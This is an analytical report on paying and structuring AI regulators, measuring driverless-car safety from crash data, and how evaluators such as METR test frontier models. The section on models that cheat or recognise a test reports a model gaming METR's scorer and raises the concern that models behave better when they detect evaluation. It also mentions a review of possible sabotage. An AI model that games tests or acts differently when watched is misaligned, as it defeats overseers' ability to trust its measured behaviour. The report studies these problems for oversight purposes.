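Some proposals would narrow the gap by changing who picks the evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes charging AI companies an evaluation fee without letting them choose the evaluator. A lenient evaluator would then earn no more than a strict one, although good tests would still cost more. There is little evidence on such arrangements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists several, including industry levies and payment by insurers, but does not yet recommend any.

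The benefit of vigilant pay also depends on the risk of disaster and on how much faster unsafe companies are. If unsafe companies are s times as fast as safe ones, the dilemma zone runs from a risk of 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s). (The paper prints these inequalities the wrong way round, but its figures fit this range.) The zone runs from 33 to 78 percent at 1.5 times the speed, and from 75 to 92 percent at four times the speed. Above the zone, companies act safely without a regulator. Below it, the model treats risk-taking as good for society, so a regulator that slows companies down is overregulating. A detection rate of about 60 percent gave the best balance.

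These ranges look strange, since a 70 percent chance of disaster counts as a risk worth taking at four times the speed. This happens because, in the basic model, a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. Bova and colleagues use large language models as an example, assuming a risk of around 50 percent and a fourfold speed advantage, and conclude that regulators would mostly overregulate. When they add harm to outsiders worth 20 percent of the benefit of having the technology early, regulation does much more good and overregulation is no longer an important concern. The version with harm to outsiders is clearly the relevant one for a risk like bioweapons.

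When the model has 10 companies instead of 50, their behaviour becomes more erratic and fewer regulators invest where society needs them to. Bova et al. warn that auditing may not be enough in that case. Cutting the number of regulators to 10 makes no difference, but this isn't very reassuring because the model leaves out competition between regulators for clients. *Certified Safe* (2024) also considers the frontier AI market too small for competing regulators. It adds that they would have little reason to share what they learn, and that developers' models may be too valuable to hand to small firms.

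An experiment with people raises a different doubt. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often they chose unsafe development. They responded more to what their opponent had just done, and tended to take more risks when behind. The experiment had no regulators, and its participants weren't running AI companies. But regulators can deter companies only if companies respond to the chance of being caught. If companies respond mostly to their rivals, a good regulator will deter them less than the model predicts.

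### Compared with a government agency

Bova and colleagues also model a government agency that regulates companies directly, with the same 60 percent detection rate. The agency deters all unsafe development in the dilemma zone, which private regulators don't do because some of them are always lapsing into low-quality testing. Outside the zone, however, the agency still punishes companies for taking risks that are worthwhile in the model, while private regulators mostly stop testing well because it isn't profitable. Bova and colleagues therefore prefer a market of private regulators when nobody knows how large the risks are.

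This conclusion follows largely from the assumptions. The agency in the model can't relax its enforcement when risks turn out to be low, though a real one could. It also has the same ability to detect unsafe behaviour as the private regulators, so comparing them can't show whether private firms would build better tests, which is the main argument for having them. Once outsiders bear much of the harm, the agency's excess caution matters less and its steadier deterrence more.

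### Tests that fall behind

In *Both eyes open*, a regulator that invests gets a detection rate of 60 percent and keeps it. AI never becomes more capable in the model, so good tests never go out of date. The model can show whether a regulator has a financial reason to pay for better tests, but not whether the tests would improve fast enough to keep up with AI.

In a separate paper on ageing tests, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, the same researchers (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) place AI systems on a scale of danger from 0 to 10 and suppose that policymakers want to know when a system passes 5. With fairly weak but even testing along the whole scale, the chance of never noticing that a system had passed 5 was just under 10 percent. When testing dropped off sharply above 6, as it might if evaluators couldn't afford harder tests, the chance rose to 40 percent. When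 they moved the threshold into the poorly tested part of the scale, the chance rose above 80 percent, even with much better tests lower on the scale. The numbers are only illustrative.

In another simulation, competition between developers reduces the money for new tests. Early investment keeps the estimates of danger accurate for a while, and everything seems to be working until AI systems move past the last well-funded tests and the error suddenly grows. Bova and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed budget between tests near the level of current systems and tests for more dangerous ones. A regulator on vigilant pay would follow this advice only if it expected to lose money for missing the more dangerous capabilities.

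That depends on what a regulator "should have" caught. In the model, this includes every unsafe company it misses. A real government might excuse a regulator that had used the standard tests of the day, and regulators could then keep old tests without being penalized, as long as everyone else kept them too. If the government excused no misses, good regulators might leave the market, because even they miss 40 percent of unsafe companies in the model.

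Neither payment scheme updates the government's definition of unsafe behaviour. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes rewarding developers for exceeding the minimum standard, because today's minimum may soon be too low.

### Finding what the regulator missed

Vigilant pay works in the model because the government discovers every failure. If it discovered only some, a low-quality regulator in the example with $2 million of pay would keep the money whenever a failure went undiscovered. Good tests would then be worth their $1 million cost only if the chance of discovery were above one half. If the government found one failure in ten, the pay would have to be more than $10 million.

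Bova et al. accept that the government would need its own knowledge of the latest AI systems and its own monitoring. They also point out that successful regulation makes regulators harder to judge, because it leaves few accidents to learn from. The government could judge regulators by how well they spot smaller lapses, but the methods that find these may not find serious dangers.

In another version of the model by Alalawi and colleagues, users refuse to adopt AI systems overseen by a regulator with a bad reputation, and regulators receive funding only when users adopt. This arrangement produced lasting enforcement and safe development when enforcement was cheap, but not when it cost more than the funding it brought in. This version assumes users know which regulators are good. A more recent model, *Trust or Check?* (2026), has users monitor AI systems themselves but treats regulation as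 fixed, so it doesn't help decide how to pay regulators.

A government that rechecks regulators' work has to decide how much to check. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) models this choice for financial auditing. The government can let experts decide after seeing each audit, which directs effort to suspicious cases. But experts who expect auditors to be careful will check less, and auditors know this. Alternatively, the government can commit in advance to a fixed amount of checking. Expert judgment works better only if the experts are good enough at recognising a failed audit, and higher checking costs favour the commitment. For frontier AI, where checks are expensive and experts have seen few failures, a commitment looks like the better choice. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat did something similar when they rechecked a random sample of pollution auditors' readings.

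Rechecking with the same test can expose a regulator that skewed its results. But if the test is out of date, the second result will probably match the first, and the government will learn that the regulator missed something only if it uses a better test or an accident happens.

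## Measuring the safety of driverless cars by counting crashes

Driverless cars, one of Clark and Hadfield's examples, are probably the easiest case in which to learn from accidents what a regulator has missed. Crashes are frequent and visible, and US companies have to report them to NHTSA. Crash rates can also be compared with those of human drivers, who in 2013 had 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A government could set an outcome goal below those rates.

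Deaths are so rare per mile, however, that counting them takes a very long time, and the cars change in the meantime.

### How many miles it takes

Suppose a car has a probability p of killing someone in any given mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

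(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A fleet that drives 300 million miles without a death can claim, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than 1 per 100 million miles, because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, reversed this calculation to find how many miles without a death would show that driverless cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

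That mileage is the minimum because it is based on a fleet with no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for a fleet with deaths and injuries.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
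| Its rate to within 20 percent, if it is about the same as the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Its rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

Measuring the death rate of driverless cars takes billions of miles because small counts vary a lot by chance. To know the rate to within 20 percent, researchers need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if driverless cars had the same death rate as human drivers.

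*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like these use a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The error is small for the 11 billion figure, which assumes about a hundred deaths, but large for a much safer fleet. If a fleet had 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula would require only 177 million miles to show that it was safer. That is too low, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million, which is still far less than 11 billion because large improvements take fewer miles to demonstrate than small ones.

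### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

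Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city. The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it sets a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver would. It also includes old cars, but this seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all vehicles and 90 percent fewer than recent models.

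Chance adds fairly little uncertainty to the 82 percent reduction. The published rates imply about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, and with counts that large, random variation would shift the reduction by only about three points either way. The human rate is less certain, because many people don't report minor injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human rate on the assumption that 32 percent go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

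Waymo's staff did the analysis, using a method from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all of whom worked at the company. Waymo has an interest in the result, but a journal reviewed the method, the crash counts come from legally required reports, and anyone can download the data and redo the comparison.

The insurer-funded IIHS made its own comparison using about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), IIHS found 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, although Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. The two reductions aren't directly comparable, because IIHS counted a broader set of crashes over an earlier period, but both comparisons found that the cars crash much less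 than people do.

### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total of 271 million miles is more than every figure for injuries in the table above, but slightly less than the smallest figure for deaths.

A fleet that has had a death must drive more miles to show that its death rate is below that of human drivers. It needs about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two. Driverless-car companies had together reported two deaths to NHTSA since 2021, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

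Waymo counts crashes that cause death or serious injury together. It reports three such crashes, 95 percent fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. The count could also rise, because Waymo doesn't classify a crash as serious until it has the police report.

This is good evidence about serious injuries, and it makes a lower death rate likely. But a car could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. A good record in ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how often something like that will happen.

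### When an update changes the car

Waymo's figures combine every version of its software because each version has too few miles on its own. The formula 3/n also assumes that the car stays the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, defends such calculations as a best case. If a safety claim needs more miles than anyone has driven even when nothing changes, it is certainly overoptimistic.

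In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature to stop them blocking buses, and with the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix in November. The fault caused no collisions, so it didn't affect the crash rate.

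Crash counts would have been slow to reveal the problem even if it had caused collisions. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, and the faulty version was in wide use for about seven weeks before the fix began. At the company's usual rate, its cars would have had about nine injury crashes in that time. If the update had made injury crashes a third more common, there would have been twelve or thirteen, and nobody could have distinguished that increase from bad luck.

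People outside Waymo noticed its cars passing stopped school buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of one case and that the Austin school district documented 19, including one in which a student had just crossed in front of the car. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's software fix had worked, since most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo installed it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

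### Freeways

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that one of the company's engineering directors pointed out that collisions are more severe on freeways, and that roadworks and policing can differ too. The published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it doesn't measure how safe the cars are on freeways.

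In six incidents in April 2026, Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo stopped its freeway service, recalled 3,871 cars to update their software, and resumed the service on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

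Despite the fix, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It then issued two more recalls. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had already fixed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

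Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so a regulator that only counted crashes would have seen nothing wrong. The incidents show a weakness in the statistics, though they don't prove that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways, which would require comparing rates for both. The formula treats each mile as a separate trial. This is roughly true of human drivers, who mostly make mistakes independently of one another. But Waymo's cars share their software, and one fault sent seven of them into roadworks on the same day. If workers had been in the cars' path, that fault could have turned a very good safety record into a bad one within a day.

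The DMV was able to act within a week of the November incidents partly because it had changed its rules in April. Before then it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and now it can limit the cars to certain roads, hours or weather. The new rules took twenty months from first draft to adoption.

### California's disengagement reports

The same rules ended the annual disengagement reports that companies testing driverless cars in California had filed since 2014. Disengagements had been out of date as a measure for years. They are counted when the self-driving system shuts off or the safety driver takes over because of a fault or a safety concern. They happen far more often than deaths, so a year's testing was enough to calculate a rate. In 2019, Waymo's test cars averaged one every 13,219 miles.

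The disengagement rate depended on much more than the car, so a better rate didn't necessarily mean a better car. Crowded city streets cause more disengagements than quiet highways, and companies differed in what they counted. Chris Urmson, who ran the driverless-car company Aurora, told Claims Journal that judging companies by this number pressured safety drivers not to take over.

Waymo and Cruise complained about the reports even though they had two of the best records, and academics and analysts shared their doubts. Companies with poor numbers had an obvious reason to complain, and one transport lawyer thought some of their objections sounded disingenuous. The DMV said the reports weren't meant for comparing companies. The reports also covered only cars with testing permits, so Waymo didn't have to file them for its commercial service in California.

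The DMV came to agree with Waymo, Cruise and Aurora six years after they criticized disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it explained that it had removed the reports because they gave no "meaningful safety insights".

Companies must now report crashes and mileage during both testing and commercial service. They must also report immobilisations, in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. The California DMV had previously learned of these from social media and the news. For cars being tested, companies must also report hard braking. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (California DMV, 2026) defines this as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or higher. Police can also issue a notice when a driverless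 car breaks a traffic law.

The braking measure is a clear improvement because the car's instruments record it and nobody has to judge whether it counts. The replacement for disengagements is more doubtful. A company now reports a safety driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or loss of performance that stops the system from driving reliably. The DMV adopted this definition after commenters asked for a measure that would spare companies from reporting routine takeovers. It excludes many takeovers that reveal little about safety, but it also gives companies more room to decide that a takeover was merely cautious and leave it unreported.

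The new measures might still miss a car that drives smoothly into a closed lane, because it hasn't crashed, got stuck or braked hard, and without a safety driver there is no takeover to report. The DMV would have to rely on a police notice, a witness or the company to learn of it.

### The same statistics for frontier models

Catastrophic harm from frontier AI models is much harder to measure this way. Take a model-year, one frontier model in public use for a year, as the equivalent of a mile, and suppose that ten model-years pass without a catastrophe such as a mass-casualty attack made possible by a model. The approximation 3/n is too rough for such a small number, but the exact equation still works:

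(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The upper bound is about 26 percent a year for each model. The actual risk could be close to zero, but ten model-years without an incident are too few to rule out a risk that almost nobody would accept. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take about 300 such model-years.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the models are independent. Ten models on sale in the same year may have similar training and safeguards and face the same attackers. If they were so alike that either all or none would fail, the ten model-years would amount to a single observation, and the upper bound would be 95 percent. Models also become more capable, and a regulator can infer very little about a model that can help to build a weapon from the clean record of earlier models that couldn't.

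People can judge a car's safety by how carefully it was built as well as by its driving record. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* reworks Kalra and Paddock's problem into the question of how much driving adds to the confidence people already had in the car because of that care. For a frontier model, most of that earlier confidence has to come from tests before release, so a regulator depends on those tests far more than it would for cars.

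Counting near misses can help because they are more common than catastrophes. The rate of catastrophes equals the rate of near misses multiplied by the share of near misses that turn into catastrophes. A regulator can measure the rate of near misses fairly quickly, but the share is difficult to measure even for cars. In Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, about 6 percent of injury crashes involved a serious injury or death. At that share, Waymo's own injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. For AI, there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate the share.

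Incident reports are more useful for finding particular faults and checking whether a fix has worked. The November incidents showed that Waymo's June update had failed, and none of them was fatal. Similarly, an AI developer could report each method people had used to get past a model's safeguards against weapons work, and a regulator could retry it after the developer's fix. This might take days, and the results would apply to the model currently in use.

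Such reports would need to include a measure of use, as crash reports need mileage, because a model with twice as many users would probably have more incidents. A developer that monitors its model closely will also find more incidents than a careless one. If a regulator punished companies for high numbers, the companies would have a reason to stop looking for incidents, much like the safety drivers Urmson worried about. Some of the most important near misses may never be reported because, unlike a crash, they may leave no visible damage. A person who has obtained help with a weapon but not yet used it may look to the developer like any other biology student.

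## How METR and other evaluators test models that keep improving

A private regulator of frontier models would have to rely mostly on tests before release, which a small group of evaluators already runs. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures how much work AI models can do without human help, and especially how far they can speed up AI research. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Commercial firms such as Irregular sell security testing to developers, and several governments have testing institutes.

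METR is an obvious candidate to become a private regulator, but it has no licence and can't make a developer change anything. It also refuses the fees that would finance a regulatory market. METR's *Featured Research* says it accepts no payment for assessing risks from frontier models, although Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access to their models and free use of them. Donations fund METR, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Its teams are small. Eleven people contributed to its November 2026 capability study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

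METR lists fifteen evaluations of particular models between March 2023 and September 2026, and it worked with the developer on twelve. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so METR could run the models without asking anyone. Anyone can buy access to a closed model once it is on sale, but only the developer can let an outsider test it earlier or look at the training records.

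Developers set the terms of that access. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. In September 2026, METR had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR called the work preliminary and didn't try to establish whether the model was aligned or whether Anthropic was complying with its own safety policy.

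Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), letting it assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR explained that it had come to think repeating such company-wide assessments was much more promising for misalignment risks than testing each model at its release. A company can use a model internally for months before selling it, and a test timed to the release does not cover that period.

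### The time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length means how long the task takes a person.

METR starts with tasks in software and AI research that a computer can score. In the original set, the shortest 66 tasks take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest are research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. METR times skilled people as they attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average.

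AI models then attempt the same tasks. They usually succeed at the short ones and fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In one form, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

where t is the task's length for a human, h is the model's time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half.

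Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and β is 0.7, a value made up for illustration. The model would succeed at about 80 percent of three-hour tasks, 50 percent of 12-hour tasks and 33 percent of 24-hour tasks. The horizon is therefore a poor guide to what anyone can safely leave the model to do. It also doesn't measure the time the model takes, which may be much shorter.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's time horizon estimates for a series of models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. It now doubles every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time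 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Critics doubt that the measure means much outside the test. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, and that the tasks are unlike real work. For example, they don't involve other agents and seldom punish mistakes. METR lists many of these differences itself. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

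These objections are stronger against using the time horizon as a legal limit than against using it to compare models. If one model can do tasks four times as long as another can under the same conditions, it is very probably more capable. But a rule requiring extra safeguards at 100 hours would need some reason to think 100 hours on METR's tasks corresponds to a particular danger, and nobody has shown that it does.

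### How long a test stays useful

A test can measure a model's ability well only if it includes tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could be fairly sure of the lower limit of its ability but not the upper limit. METR's estimate of 12 hours had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

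If ability doubles at a steady rate, the time left before models reach the hardest tasks in a test is roughly

useful life = doubling time × log₂(hardest task ÷ current ability)

METR's test had 228 tasks in early 2026, but only five of them took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If the hardest task takes 16 hours, models can now do 12-hour tasks, and that length doubles every four months, models would reach the hardest task in 4 × log₂(16/12), or about 1.7 months. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from 12 hours to 16.

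Even that figure is uncertain, because it depends on knowing the current ability. If the true time horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the test would stay useful for more than six months, but if it was 66 hours, the test was already no longer useful.

What happened fits the shorter estimates. On 29 January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks that includes 31 that take people eight hours or longer. It acknowledged that the latest models already failed relatively few of them. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the next month. On 5 March, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the test was nearly saturated. In mid-January she had predicted that the best model would probably have a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

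Adding longer tasks extends a test's life by less than one might hope. The table starts from a current ability of 12 hours.

| Hardest task, in human working time | Useful life if ability doubles every four months | Useful life if it doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1.7 months | 0.8 months |
| 40 hours, or a working week | 6.9 months | 3.5 months |
| 160 hours, or four working weeks | 15 months | 7.5 months |
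| 2,000 hours, or about a working year | 30 months | 15 months |

A task that takes 50 working weeks keeps a test useful for less than two years longer than a task that takes one. Timing a person on the longer task also takes a year, and by then much of the test's useful life has gone. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed for skilled work in another study, one attempt would cost $300,000, and METR would want several people to try each task.

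METR has therefore had to estimate how long people would take. Newsroom America reports that the November 2026 update added tasks far longer than those in the original set, with estimated human times. The longer tasks let the test measure more capable models but make its scale less reliable, because an error in the estimated human time causes an error in the model's horizon. Cotra had already cited guessed times as one reason for the noise in the spring.

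### Tests that have no top score

Evaluators can also avoid saturation by using tasks that nobody can finish. In July 2026 METR proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI model would make equal progress on a problem. The model makes more progress than the human with a smaller budget and less with a larger one.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR used interviews and an AI model's estimates to calculate that humans spent about $2,500 on each further 1 percent of speed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and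 Opus 4.1, were noise, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent.

By September METR was using a constrained version of the contest as one of the five tasks in its test of Opus 5.5, so it can evidently put a new kind of test into use within a couple of months. Models can't get a perfect score on a contest like this, but it can still become less informative, because each further improvement is harder to find and to distinguish from chance.

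The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models that could already do most of the older tasks still had plenty of room to improve on these.

But METR's staff had to decide what counted as useful. One evaluator might judge a proposed experiment more generously than another, whereas an automatic score is the same whoever runs the test. If private regulators with paying clients moved to tests that rely on human judgement, they would be less likely to test the wrong thing but would have more opportunities to be lenient. A second group could mark a sample of the same work without knowing which model or regulator it came from. This would cost more but make favouritism easier to detect.

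### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Harder tasks don't help if a model cheats on them. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these measurements robust. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) adds that the highest figure was outside the range in which METR considers the test reliable.

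At a doubling time of four months, the difference between the lowest and highest figures is about a year and a half of progress. There are arguments for each way of scoring. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may well have been able to, and getting around the scorer can itself take considerable skill. A regulator concerned with dangerous abilities would be unwise to count every such attempt as a failure.

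A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's engine software did this with emissions tests, cutting pollution in the laboratory and letting it rise on the road. An AI model might do the same without being programmed to, if it picks up signs that a situation is artificial and acts more carefully. METR raised this concern in March 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. If models recognise tests, good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. The problem is worse for tests of a model's intentions than for tests of its abilities, because a model can't pass a difficult programming task just by noticing that it is a test.

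Evaluators can look for other evidence, but they need more than a few days with the finished model. To investigate an incident thoroughly, METR wants to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. All of this depends on the developer's cooperation.

### Research acceleration at Anthropic

METR received much of this kind of access in autumn 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than regulators expect. The useful-life formula would also give shorter times, as in the right-hand column of the table.

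From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic. The data included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, records of code and headcount, and surveys of employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

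METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

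METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. It attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

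The estimate has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later change look larger. But METR might have underestimated the acceleration if recent growth was still speeding up. The doubling is a reasonable central estimate, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as precise.

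An evaluator that tested only released models could have missed much of this acceleration. Anthropic's published estimate of the pace, which left out the newest internal models, was 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR's estimate was higher because it included them. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump.

In return for the access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's report of about 100 pages. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. They did, so METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's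 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

Both reasons are believable, and the second is about safety. But outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for business reasons. A government regulator with the legal power to see the full report could check METR's reasoning without publishing the report.

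METR also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in August, comparing it with a private version and other internal data. In the public report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports. The August statement and METR's estimate for October don't measure quite the same thing, so the gap between them doesn't by itself prove that the report understated the acceleration. METR's conclusion is more persuasive because METR had seen the data behind the report.

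METR found a company's account of its own risks too reassuring on a very important question. It could do so because it had the company's internal figures, which an auditor working from the published document would not have had. This is useful evidence about the duty to plan that Coglianese and Crum favour.

### What evaluators stand to lose

METR can lose access if it finds fault, even though it takes no fees for this work and so has no paying client to lose. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote bills on AI auditors, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that some evaluators feel they must be careful what they say about developers, because "we want them to let us back in".

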